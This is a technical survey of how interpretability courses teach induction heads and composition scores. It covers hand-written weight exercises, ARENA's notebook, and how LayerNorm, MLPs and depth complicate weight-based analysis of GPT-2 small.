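Singh and colleagues recommend ablations over scores computed from weights. To find out which heads work together, they left one head active in each layer and kept the layer-1 values. With only heads 0.2 and 1.3 active, the model still reached 90%. They found six such paths from the three previous-token heads to three induction heads. They also computed composition scores for the same model. The strongest connections stood out, including K-composition from 0.2 to 1.1 and 1.3, and V-composition from 0.6 to 1.3. The rest of the scores were much noisier than the ablation results.

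Some of that noise may come from the version of the score they used. Their simplified formula multiplies the earlier head's W_O by the later head's W_Q, W_K or W_V, instead of using the full products W_OV and W_QK. Unlike the full products, these separate matrices can change without affecting the head. For example, if a later head has W_Q = W_K = [1 0; 0 1] and the earlier head writes only in the first dimension, the simplified K score is 1/√2, or 0.71. Multiplying the second row of W_K by 10 and dividing the second row of W_Q by 10 leaves W_QK, and therefore the head, unchanged, but the simplified score falls to 1/√101, or 0.10. The original formula gives 0.71 in both cases.

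The model's size probably matters too. If its heads have eight dimensions each, the scores of random pairs with equal singular values typically differ from the chance score by about 8%, compared with 1% in GPT-2 small. The comparison is therefore a good reason to be cautious about small models and simplified scores, but weaker evidence against the original formula.

Ablations can also mislead, as Singh and colleagues point out, when several heads can do the same job. Head 1.3 alone gets about 98% of the sequences right, but so do the other seven layer-1 heads together without it, so removing one head at a time would make most of them look useless. A composition score avoids this problem because the product of two heads' matrices doesn't depend on whether a third head can do the same job.

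Weights also don't depend on a choice of inputs, which Yamagiwa and colleagues point to as an advantage. This advantage is small in the Omniglot experiment, where researchers can test the model on every training sequence. It is larger for GPT-2 small, because nobody can run that model on every possible text, and an ablation on one kind of sentence could miss a connection that matters only in another. But a score covers all inputs by treating every direction in the stream alike, including directions that no text uses, so it can't show which connections matter.

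*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) tests how much one can learn about a model without running it. Kundu trained three character-level transformers on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Each had four layers of six heads, with MLPs and LayerNorm. Kundu removed the embedding and unembedding, so nobody could run the models on text, and gave the remaining weights to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Claude could do any calculation on the weights but was not allowed to pass inputs through them. Among other tests, it computed composition scores and compared them with random baselines, though the prompt had not suggested this.

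Kundu had measured the heads beforehand by running the complete models on repeated random characters. Each model had one clear induction head, and Claude named it in all 15 attempts. Every head Claude named also had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. So the weights were enough to rank the heads correctly, but they were less useful for deciding how many to name, as Claude often included extra heads whose measured scores were only 0.03 to 0.19. The experiment doesn't show how much composition scores contributed to the success, because Claude also examined eigenvalues and worked out which heads attend to fixed positions.

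Claude never found head 2.0, the strongest previous-token head in the Python model, because it had concluded that previous-token heads must be in layer 0, as they are in a two-layer model. A student who moves from the toy models to GPT-2 small could easily make the same mistake, since one of GPT-2 small's previous-token heads, 4.11, is in layer 4.

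## How courses turn the two-layer model into exercises

In exercises written by Anthropic's researchers, students are given an algorithm and have to produce weights that carry it out. Students using ARENA's notebook get a trained two-layer model and have to work out its algorithm. A student can be good at one task and poor at the other. Several other courses skip both and start with GPT-2.

### Writing weights by hand

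The exercises from Transformer Circuits start with questions students can answer on paper, such as which two of a head's four matrices control where it attends. Students then build a virtual attention head that copies information from two tokens earlier. The residual stream has 16 dimensions, each head has four, and both heads attend to the previous token. Head 1, in the first layer, has to copy dimensions 0 to 3 into dimensions 8 to 11. Head 2, in the second layer, has to copy three more dimensions of the previous token and one dimension of the token before that.

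In one of many valid answers, head 2 reads dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and writes them to dimensions 12 to 15. Head 1 has already filled dimension 8 with the previous token's dimension 0, so dimension 15 receives information from two tokens back. Multiplying the two OV matrices gives a 16-by-16 matrix with a single 1, which connects dimension 0 to dimension 15. By the exercise's count, the two heads use seven eighths of their capacity for the previous token and one eighth for the token two back.

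Students also add the two OV matrices to see what the pair copies from one token back. The sum contains eight 1s instead of the expected seven. The extra 1 connects dimension 8 to dimension 15, because head 2 also copies whatever the previous token had in dimension 8 before head 1 wrote there. The virtual head therefore works without interference only if the embedding leaves dimension 8 empty. Students can see this by writing out every entry, but not from a diagram of the two heads.

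The same circuit is a good test case for composition scores. Each OV matrix has four 1s, so its norm is 2. Their product has norm 1, so the V-composition score is 1 / (2 × 2) = 0.25. Random matrices in a 16-dimensional stream score about 1/√16, which is also 0.25. A student who subtracts this random baseline would get zero for a virtual head that works perfectly.

In one warm-up question, students explain what they can learn about two heads from W_V^2 W_O^1 and its singular values. For this circuit, the product is a 4-by-4 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1. It has one nonzero singular value, so exactly one dimension passes from head 1 to head 2. The singular values are more informative than the score, at least for weights written by hand. In a trained model, hardly any singular value is exactly zero, and their sizes depend on how the model happens to divide each OV matrix between W_O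 and W_V.

The longest exercise builds an induction head by pointer arithmetic. Students first write queries and keys for attending to tokens with similar content, then for attending to the current position, and then for attending to the previous position, which uses a rotation. To find an earlier copy of the current token, they combine the content match with a penalty on the current position, scaled by a constant β. If β is too small, the head divides its attention between the current token and the earlier copy. If β is too large, the head attends more to distant tokens that don't match, because the waves that encode position can have opposite signs there. Students then copy the earlier token's position and rotate it forward by one.

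The last exercise covers the induction head that uses K-composition with a previous-token head. Students write all four matrices for the previous-token head but only W_Q and W_K for the induction head, so they show how the induction head finds the right position but not how it copies the token at that position.

On the blog Fruit of Preterition, a learner describes an easier route in six steps, from "if the current token is A, write B" to a full induction head. Students can write any statement into the residual stream, such as "the previous token is A", without choosing dimensions for it. This makes the algorithm easier to see, but it removes the shortage of space that causes a real head's messages to overlap. Some interference still remained. In an exercise that cycles from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, the learner tried for 20 minutes to remove the unwanted terms and failed. Softmax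 alone can produce such terms, because it never gives a position exactly zero attention.

Writing weights by hand tests whether a student understands an algorithm well enough to specify every entry, but it can't show whether a trained model uses that algorithm. When Elhage and colleagues froze their two-layer model's attention patterns, they found that virtual heads, the first circuit students build, contributed little to its predictions.

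### Inferring the circuit in ARENA's notebook

ARENA's notebook also introduces students to TransformerLens, as *How ARENA course material gets made* mentions. Students first run the model on text and later multiply its weight matrices.

| Step | What students compute | What they find | Needs text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | average attention to the current, previous and first token | head 0.7 attends to the previous token | yes |
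| Repeated random tokens | average attention to the token after the earlier copy | heads 1.4 and 1.10 are induction heads | yes |
| OV copying | share of tokens that raise their own logit most | about 31% for head 1.4, and 96% for 1.4 and 1.10 together | no |
| Previous-token QK circuit | attention of head 0.7 from position vectors alone | nearly all of it goes to the previous position | no |
| Splitting attention scores | the scores of head 1.4, divided by source | the largest part pairs the embedding in the query with head 0.7 in the key | yes |
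| Composition scores | Q, K and V scores for all pairs, with a random baseline | head 0.7 has high K scores with heads 1.4 and 1.10 | no |

For the random-token step, students repeat a random sequence of n tokens. In the second half, the earlier copy of the current token is n positions back, and the token after that copy is n − 1 positions back. An induction head attends to this second position, so its attention pattern has a diagonal stripe, which students can detect by averaging the entries along that diagonal.

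The OV result is the notebook's best lesson in interpreting a weak score. Head 1.4 looks like a poor copier by itself. Even when a token counts as copied if its own logit is among the top five, the head copies only about 48% of tokens. However, heads 1.4 and 1.10 have similar attention patterns, and the sum of their OV matrices copies almost every token.

In the QK step, students compute head 0.7's attention from position vectors alone. The result shows that position is enough to make the head attend to the previous token. Because the calculation leaves out token embeddings, it doesn't show when particular tokens change this pattern, as an apostrophe did in the model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied.

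The splitting step comes closest to testing composition directly. Students split head 1.4's attention scores into their 196 terms and compare the terms by standard deviation, which ignores any amount shared by all source positions. The largest term pairs the current token's embedding with head 0.7's output at the source position, an example of K-composition.

Students already know which three heads to look for when they reach the composition scores. High scores for the expected pairs are reassuring, but the exercise doesn't test whether students could find the circuit from the scores. In a harder version, students would rank all 144 pairs and name the heads before running the model, much as Claude had to do in Kundu's experiment.

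The notebook's guidance follows from how ARENA makes its exercises. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes a designer who replicates a known result, then divides the code into exercises that each test one idea. Places where the designer got stuck become hints, and each section should end with a satisfying result. This method probably helps students finish, but it gives them little practice in abandoning a hypothesis. The 31% figure is about the closest they come to that practice, and the next exercise explains the figure for them.

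### Going beyond the standard circuit

*Induction head circuits for longer sequences*, an independent analysis, shows what a student can try next. It uses the two-layer attention-only model from TransformerLens, in which head 0.3 is the previous-token head and head 1.6 is an induction head. Head 0.0 attends to the last four or five tokens, most strongly to the token two positions back.

The author built sequences such as "A X B … C X D … A X", where matching X alone doesn't determine whether B or D should come next. The model gave B an average probability of 6.5% and D 1.3%, so it must also have used the A before the last X. The author predicted that B's advantage would disappear once the distinguishing token was too far back for head 0.0 to reach.

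| Length of repeated sequence | Probability of B | Probability of D | Logit of B minus logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.1% | 6.13 |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.3% | 2.65 |
| 4 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.32 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 4.9% | −0.14 |

The prediction held, and the author then patched heads one at a time to see which mattered. The original text ended in "A X" and the altered text in "C X". The author measured how far a head's output from the original run restored the preference for B. Heads 0.0 and 0.3 both mattered at length 3, while at lengths 4 and 5 head 0.0 mattered most and head 0.3 less.

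The previous-token head may contribute more to longer matches than this patching test shows. The two texts are identical up to the final repeat, and a position can't receive information from later ones, so the keys at B and D are the same in both runs and patching a layer-0 head can't change them. The test therefore detects what layer-0 heads add to the queries but misses the K-composition in the standard induction circuit.

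### University courses and Hilton's curriculum

In a spring course at Northeastern University (2026), teams of students write research papers on how language models encode concepts from fields outside computer science. The main example in the week on circuits, *Week 8*, is the set of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that helps the model predict "John" after "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the milk to".

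Students there learn to distinguish the kinds of composition by path patching. They patch an earlier head's output separately into a later head's queries, keys and values, then classify the composition by which input has the largest effect. Unlike weight products, this tests what the model uses on those sentences. But this rule can miss a second kind of composition. In Adhikari's two-layer model, it would identify only Q-composition, although the model also needed V-composition.

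Riemenschneider's (2024) Heidelberg session, *Mechanistic Interpretability Fundamentals*, spends more time on one-layer models, including skip-trigrams and the bugs they cause, than on induction heads, which get one slide. It ends with discussion questions rather than a coding task. An instructor can use such questions to check whether a student knows why a second layer helps, but not whether the student could find a circuit in trained weights. The reading list in *llm interp tau*, a course repository apparently from Tel Aviv University, focuses more on analyzing weights. Its week on attention heads includes a paper on inferring what heads do from their parameters and another on communication between layers.

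In the *Interpretability* topic of Jacob Hilton's self-study programme, *Deep Learning Curriculum*, students either train a small network to recognise handwritten digits and try to explain it, or find the induction heads in GPT-2. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, one learner reports spending about eight hours on the GPT-2 exercise, mostly on ARENA's material. The learner identified the heads from their attention patterns and from how much each head added to the correct token's logit.

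Neither method multiplies the weights of two heads, so a student can complete Hilton's exercise without learning which earlier heads feed the induction heads, or through which inputs. The exercise shows that a behavioural test that works on two layers also works on twelve, but it doesn't show whether the weight-based explanation also applies to twelve.

### Evidence about what students learn

No published study seems to have tested whether these exercises help students analyze the weights of an unfamiliar model. The best course data come from ARENA, which surveyed the 26 people who completed its programme in May and June 2026. Their average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and their average confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2.

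These are self-ratings from a selective programme with 571 applicants, and nearly half of the participants had or were pursuing a doctorate. The interpretability week also covered about ten other topics, so the increase can't be credited to the two-layer model. Confidence is an especially weak measure here because Fruit of Preterition reports that its author's friends keep discovering they understand transformers less well than they thought.

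Finishing the material is also difficult. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a programme with weekly Saturday sessions, estimated on average that they would have had a 41.8% chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone. Nine of the 19 who answered put their chances at 30% or lower.

The closest controlled experiment covers other techniques. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 61 non-experts one of two browser tools. One was PatchLens, which displays a model's provisional predictions at each layer and lets users move activations from one run to another. The other was Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the architecture. Of the 32 people who used PatchLens, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. But they can't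 be assumed to have learned more because they explored more. The comparison of knowledge afterwards was inconclusive, so the experiment does not show that PatchLens taught more or that the tools taught equally well.

Northeastern has invited students to take part in a study of its course's learning outcomes. For now, most evidence about weight-level exercises comes from learners' write-ups and forum comments, which can reveal particular confusions but not how common they are. One learner's write-up, *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example*, describes understanding QK and OV circuits algebraically but lacking intuition about how they work in practice. In the work journal *6/27*, another learner summarizes the eigenvalue test for copying but is unsure how anyone computed it. The journal also refers to a "KV circuit" where it means the QK circuit, a slip that matters because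 the framework exists to keep keys and values separate.

### Mistakes in explanations and calculations

*Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), a chapter that students wrote for a 2024 course at Northeastern, contains a more serious confusion. It describes a previous-token head that looks back for an earlier "cat" and recalls that "sat" came next, but the induction head does that search. The previous-token head only attends one position back, so at the first "sat", before any text has repeated, it copies the information that the token before was "cat".

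Later in the chapter, Demidov and Goswami correctly explain that the induction head uses K-composition to match information about preceding tokens with the current one. But they also describe the head as attending to tokens that were followed by the current token, which is backwards. On "the cat sat … cat", the head would then attend to "the" instead of "sat". They attribute this definition to the paper by Olsson and colleagues, so the wording may not be their own. Writing the weights for a single example would expose both errors, because the matrices would direct attention to the wrong positions.

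The teaching material from Northeastern University has a similar slip. For "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", it suggests that induction could produce "John" as the token after the first "Mary". That token is "and". The final token is also "to", not "Mary", and "the" follows the earlier "to", so a simple induction head would favour "the". A student could catch this by marking the destination token, its earlier copy and the token after that copy before discussing any heads.

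Matrix order causes trouble because some sources write vectors as rows and others as columns. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) warn in *Formulation*, another student chapter from Northeastern, that a popular primer is confusing for mathematicians because it treats the stream vector as a row and multiplies by weights on the right. Riemenschneider's equation for a one-layer model mixes the two conventions. Its direct path gives a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, while its attention term gives one row per position, so the two terms can't be added as written.

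TransformerLens also uses row vectors, whereas Elhage and colleagues use columns. W_QK is the same in both conventions, but the library's W_OV is the transpose of theirs. Both versions are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, so a student who puts the library's matrix into the original composition formulas gets no error message. The A B C A circuit shows how bad the result can be:

| Score | Correct | With the library's W_OV in the original formulas |
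|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | 0 | 0.577 |
| K-composition | 0.577 | 0 |
| V-composition | 0 | 0.577 |

The student would report the two kinds of composition that are absent and miss the one that is present. The K score needs W_QK^2 (W_OV^1)^T in the library's convention, and the V score needs W_OV^1 W_OV^2. Students can find such mistakes quickly by running their code on a circuit with known scores. Even experts make these mistakes. For example, Anthropic's team published its original composition diagram with matrices in the wrong order.

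Omitting the random baseline leads to a less visible error. A raw score of 0.040 is slightly above the baseline in ARENA's model (0.036) but below it in attn-only-2l (0.044). A student who compares the raw scores would conclude that composition is equally strong in both models. Even a score well above the baseline does not prove that the model uses the connection, which only an ablation or patching experiment can test.

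Loftus and colleagues also write in their chapter that one can "lightly ignore" LayerNorm, because its learned weights can be folded into the next layer. The folding is valid, but it doesn't remove the division by the standard deviation, so the advice works for intuition but not as a rule for calculation. ARENA's students don't face this problem because their model has no LayerNorm.

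## What LayerNorm does to an analysis of weights

Students' exact matrix calculations on ARENA's model rely on it having no LayerNorm. GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms, and their divisions can change attention scores even when the weights stay the same.

### Three steps that fold and one that doesn't

The first of LayerNorm's four steps, centring, subtracts the mean, which is the same as multiplying the stream vector x by a fixed matrix, C = I − J/768, where J is a matrix of ones. The other steps divide the result by the standard deviation, σ, multiply it by a diagonal matrix D that holds the learned weights, and add the learned bias vector, β. A head's key is therefore

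W_K (D C x / σ + β) + b_K = (W_K D C) x / σ + (W_K β + b_K)

A student can fold LayerNorm into the weights by replacing W_K with W_K D C and b_K with W_K β + b_K. This leaves the division as the only separate step and doesn't change the model's output. W_Q and W_V fold in the same way, so W_QK becomes C D W_QK D C. Yamagiwa and colleagues explain that one can also replace W_O with C W_O, because every later LayerNorm would remove the mean of a head's output. The bias β matters even in a model without query biases, because folding turns it into a query bias.

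A student can fold the final LayerNorm into the unembedding, but in GPT-2 they first have to give the unembedding its own copy of the matrix it shares with the embedding. It's best to check the fold in 32-bit arithmetic. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a large apparent error after folding came from 16-bit rounding.

The division can't be folded into the weights because σ differs from one stream vector to the next. At the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, σ depends only on the token and its position, so one could compute all 51 million possible values without running the model. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* to analyse the first layer's attention from weights alone, with LayerNorm fully included. In later layers, σ also depends on what earlier heads and MLPs have added to the stream, and therefore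 on the preceding text.

### Doubling the divisor in the A B C A circuit

With the folded matrices, and leaving out terms that are the same for every source, the attention score from position i to position j is

x_i^T W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j) + b_Q^T W_K x_j / σ_j

Suppose the A B C A circuit has no query bias, σ is the same at every position, and the factor of 5 in W_QK^2 already accounts for σ. We can also ignore centring. The scores from the last A are then 0, 5, 0 and 0, as before, and B's position gets 0.98 of the attention.

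Now suppose that σ doubles at B's position. The score there falls from 5 to 2.5, and the attention weight falls to

e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + 3) = 0.80

The doubling happens without any change to the weights, and it could come from a component that has nothing to do with induction. For example, if the stream has two extra dimensions that no head reads, writing 1.5 and −1.5 there at B's position exactly doubles the standard deviation.

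The prediction worsens more than the change in attention alone would cause, because the same LayerNorm also precedes the values. The value at B is half as large, so the head adds 1.60 to B's logit instead of 3.92. B's probability falls from 0.93 to 0.46, just above A's 0.42.

The K-composition score is 0.577 before and after, because its formula contains only W_QK^2 and W_OV^1. A student who relied on it would conclude that the two heads communicate equally well in both cases.

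LayerNorm also changes the result of the earlier example in which the previous-token head wrote 10 in an unread seventh dimension. Without LayerNorm, this lowered the K score to 0.099 but didn't change the attention. With LayerNorm, it makes the divisor at B's position about 7.1 times larger, so the attention score falls to 0.70 and B gets only 0.40 of the attention. The low K score now matches the drop in attention, but only by coincidence, because if an MLP wrote the same 10, the attention would fall just as far while the K score stayed at 0.577.

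The divisor at a source position can also change which position gets the most attention. If two sources would score 5 and 4, dividing the first score by 1.5 lowers it to 3.3, so the second source gets more attention. Without a query bias, the divisor at the destination can't change the ranking of sources, because it divides all their scores equally and only makes attention flatter or sharper. With a query bias, it can change the ranking, since σ_i doesn't divide the bias term. Suppose the first term of the formula gives two sources 4 and 0, and the bias term gives them 0 and 3. Their total scores are 4 and 3, but if σ_i doubles, the totals become 2 and 3.

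### Why folding changes composition scores

Folding changes the matrices in the composition formula without changing what the model computes. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the earlier head writes only to the first, and the later head has W_QK = [1 0; 0 1]. Before folding, the K-composition score is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

If the learned weights of the later head's LayerNorm are 1 and 0.1, folding them in gives W_QK = [1 0; 0 0.01], because they apply to both the query and the key. The K score rises to almost exactly 1. If the learned weights are 0.1 and 1, the K score falls to 0.01. The folded scores are more informative because they include the factors by which the model multiplies each dimension before the head uses it, which the original matrices leave out.

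The effect is large in GPT-2 small. In an appendix, Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each kind of composition, first using the original weights and then using the folded and centred ones.

| | Pairs in the top 20 both times |
|---|---|
| Q-composition | 1 |
| K-composition | 4 |
| V-composition | 11 |

Only 16 of the 60 entries remained, although the two sets of weights produce the same output. With their own measure, the projection kernel, 57 remained. After preprocessing, many pairs of heads also appeared in the lists for both Q- and K-composition, so the scores distinguished the two less well.

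The researchers do not explain why scores that involve queries and keys change more than those that involve only values and outputs. One likely reason is that W_QK contains two matrices that follow a LayerNorm, W_Q and W_K, so folding multiplies it by the LayerNorm's learned weights twice. W_OV contains only one such matrix, W_V, so folding multiplies it by those weights once.

The pairs that look important can therefore depend on which version of TransformerLens a student uses. Its old loader folded and centred weights by default. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, added a loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for folding and centring, and version 4.0 removed the old loader in September.

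### Comparing paths through different layers

Path expansion still works with LayerNorm if one takes the attention patterns and divisors from a particular run. Each path then has its own set of divisors. For a virtual head that moves information from position k to j and then to i, the contribution to the logits is

A^2_ij A^1_jk W_U W_OV^2 W_OV^1 x_k / (σ_i σ_j σ_k)

Here σ_k is the divisor in the LayerNorm before the earlier head, σ_j is the divisor in the one before the later head, and σ_i is the divisor in the final LayerNorm. The direct path from the embedding is divided only by σ_i.

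Suppose two virtual heads in GPT-2 small, one from layers 0 and 1 and the other from layers 5 and 9, would each add 6 to a logit before LayerNorm's division. If the divisors multiply to 3 for the first and 12 for the second, the heads actually add 2 and 0.5, but an analysis of the weights alone would rank them as equal. Elhage and colleagues name this as the main drawback of leaving the division out of their equations, and give virtual heads from different layers as their example. Even two heads in the same layer are directly comparable only when they attend to the same source position, because the divisor σ varies between positions.

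### Is it only a rescaling?

Elhage and colleagues defend the omission by noting that σ is a single positive number for each vector. Multiplying by a number commutes with every matrix in a path, so the division can make a path stronger or weaker but can't change which tokens it favours. They treat the division as a variable weight on each path. The argument is sound for a path to the logits with fixed attention patterns, where an OV table that shows copying still does so after division by any σ.

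The defence is also reasonable in practice when σ hardly varies. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, notes that σ doesn't differ much between texts, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the stream vector at the first position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, so information that an earlier head wrote there reaches later heads at a small fraction of its original size.

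The defence is weakest for attention, because rescaling one source's key changes its score relative to the others, and softmax turns this into a different attention pattern. Kamoda and colleagues go further and argue that the divisor in effect works as an if-then condition on position. They identify LayerNorm as the reason GPT-2's first layer attends strongly to the first token.

Another problem is that removing any component changes the divisor for all the others. Direct logit attribution, a common way to estimate how much a head adds directly to a token's logit, ignores this change and uses the final divisor from the normal run. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the real effect of subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream and recomputing the divisor. Across 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, the average error in GPT-2 small was 49% of the average size of the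 real effect.

This figure is for the correct token's logit alone, so part of the error comes from scaling all the logits together. If removing a head changes the divisor by 1%, a logit of 20 moves by about 0.2, which may be more than the head itself contributed. This scaling changes the model's confidence but never changes which token ranks first.

Confidence neurons in the last MLP seem to exist to change LayerNorm's divisor. Multiplying their output weights by the unembedding gives almost zero, so they would look unimportant in an analysis of the weights alone. But their output makes the residual stream vector longer, which increases the final LayerNorm's divisor and shrinks every logit. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the same replacement had no effect.

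### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

σ is more than a nuisance, because it can't always be replaced with a constant. When Heimersheim fixed σ in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 small at once, the model broke and further training didn't repair it. The loss either became NaN or stayed well above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among all the tokens would give 10.8.

Removing the divisions one at a time worked, with some fine-tuning after each removal so that the model could adapt. Heimersheim used this order:

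1. the LayerNorms before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last
2. the LayerNorms before attention, for queries and keys only
3. the same LayerNorms for values, which were harder to remove
4. the final LayerNorm

The first position and end-of-text tokens initially needed their own, larger constant, but Heimersheim removed these special cases at the end. The whole procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor.

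Baroni and colleagues scaled the method up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They calculated each constant at the moment of removal, because σ drifts during fine-tuning, and added a penalty for differences in σ between positions. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that both projects used for fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
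|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Heimersheim) | 3.095 | 2.966 | 3.000 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 small (Baroni and colleagues) | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals here only because they had extra training on this kind of text. The fair comparison is with models that had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would produce a slightly larger gap, 0.05. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap in Baroni and colleagues' experiments.

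Rare failures can also distort an average loss. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because of three texts out of about 10,000. Those texts contained control characters or spacing missing from the fine-tuning data. With those kinds of text filtered out, the loss was 2.40, close to the original model's 2.37.

These results prove that a model can learn to do without the division, but the original model may still use it. Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later version of their paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that these models don't need it to maintain comparable performance. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since GPT-2 small stopped working when Heimersheim removed every division without retraining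 in between.

The final LayerNorm seems to serve a different purpose from the others. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, point out that it prevents a model from lowering its loss just by making the last stream vector longer. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its logits. They trained small models on simple stories and gradually replaced the internal divisions with constants during training, which raised the loss by about 0.7 to 1.5%. When they removed the final division as well, they had to add a penalty to keep the logits from growing.

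Removing only the internal LayerNorms would be enough to study how heads compose. The final LayerNorm comes after every head, so it can't affect any attention score.

### Did the heads stay the same?

In the models without LayerNorm, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to zero. A student can also compare paths through different layers, because every LayerNorm divisor is now a constant that folds into the weights. Attention patterns still depend on the text through softmax, and the MLPs are still nonlinear.

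Removing LayerNorm didn't improve the accuracy of attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate what patching an activation would do. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts about who gave something to whom. They therefore suspect that softmax and the MLPs cause most of the error in the estimates.

The evidence that the models without LayerNorm work like the originals is encouraging but indirect. On those prompts, patching the residual stream at each layer and position gave very similar results in GPT-2 small with and without LayerNorm. The two models therefore carry the relevant information at similar layers and positions, but many different sets of heads could produce that result.

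In GPT-2 Medium, however, the vector at the first position was no longer unusually long. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55% to 45%, so some heads must have changed where they attend. The model also became overconfident. Baroni and colleagues therefore recommend caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals. In the blog post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim expected many similarities after so little training, but not identical mechanisms. The aim was a model almost as good as GPT-2 and easier to interpret, whether or not it matched the original.

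### Weight analysis of masked diffusion models

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi used the method to study induction. They trained attention-only masked diffusion models with LayerNorm and measured the models' behaviour before removing it. To analyse the weights, they replaced each σ with a constant calibrated on training data, folded LayerNorm into the neighbouring matrices and briefly fine-tuned the result.

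This let them split an induction head's attention score into terms that add up exactly, which is how they found the large joint Q- and K-composition term in all six models. They also checked the weights against ablations. In the two-layer models, removing the main previous-token head lowered the induction score, which measures how much repeating a random sequence raises the log-probability of the correct token, by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, more than half the total.

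Catruna and Radoi acknowledge that the mechanism in the original models could still differ. The two versions compare as follows:

| | With LayerNorm | Folded, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, two layers | 117.5 | 117.2 |
| Induction score, two layers | 4.13 | 3.67 |
| Induction score, three layers | 4.47 | 4.64 |

Removing LayerNorm from the two-layer models hardly changed their perplexity, which is another way to express the average loss, but the induction score fell by 11%. A small difference in loss is therefore weak evidence that a particular circuit has survived. A student who analyses GPT-2 small without LayerNorm should run the repeated random-token test on both versions, and check that heads such as 4.11 still attend to the same positions, before applying the results to the original model.

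## MLPs, position embeddings and depth

Fine-tuning can remove the LayerNorm divisions from GPT-2 small, but its twelve MLPs remain, and path expansion can't continue through them. GPT-2 small also stores position in the residual stream, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and has many components between most pairs of heads. A calculation that is exact in ARENA's model can therefore fail to detect a working circuit in GPT-2 small.

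### Where path expansion stops

Path expansion works as far as the input to the neurons. Let W_in be the matrix that turns the stream into 3,072 neuron inputs, and let F stand for the layer-0 heads, as before. In a one-layer model the neuron inputs are

W_in (I + F) W_E = W_in W_E + W_in F W_E

Elhage and colleagues point out that one can read these terms like those for the logits. The first gives each token's effect on a neuron at the token's own position, and the second gives the token's effect when a head attends to it. W_U W_out gives the effect of each neuron in the last MLP on the logits. Only the GELU between W_in and W_out blocks the expansion.

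GELU multiplies a neuron's input z by Φ(z), the probability that a random number from a standard bell curve is below z. The multiplier is 0.98 for an input of 2 and 0.02 for an input of −2. Ignoring biases, the MLP's output is

W_out G(x) W_in x

where G(x) is a diagonal matrix of 3,072 multipliers. They depend on x, so the MLP has no fixed matrix.

An MLP can change a vector's direction, whereas LayerNorm's division only rescales the vector. Suppose a head adds 1 to the inputs of two neurons, one of which raises the logit of "Ann" and the other that of "Bob". If the rest of the stream brings the two inputs to 2 and −2, nearly all of the head's contribution goes to "Ann". If it brings them to −2 and 2, nearly all of the contribution goes to "Bob", even though the head and all the weights are the same.

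A student could save the multipliers from a run and freeze them, as Elhage and colleagues froze attention patterns. The paths would then add up exactly, but only for that text.

### One key in GPT-2 small

In a text of the form "A B … A", suppose that induction head 5.5 attends from the last A to B because head 4.11 has copied information from the first A to B. Leaving biases aside, the residual stream that head 4.11 reads at the first A is a sum of 54 vectors: the token embedding, the position vector, and the outputs of 48 heads and four MLPs. After LayerNorm, head 4.11 multiplies this whole sum by its W_OV.

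In ARENA's model, the previous-token head is in layer 0, so its values come from the token embedding alone. The table W_E^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 W_E relies on this. For heads 4.11 and 5.5, the same table includes only one of the 54 vectors that head 4.11 reads at A. It also simplifies the query, which head 5.5 computes from a sum of 67 vectors at the last A. The attention score has 67 × 67 = 4,489 terms, compared with 196 in ARENA's model, even without splitting the output of head 4.11 into its own 54 parts.

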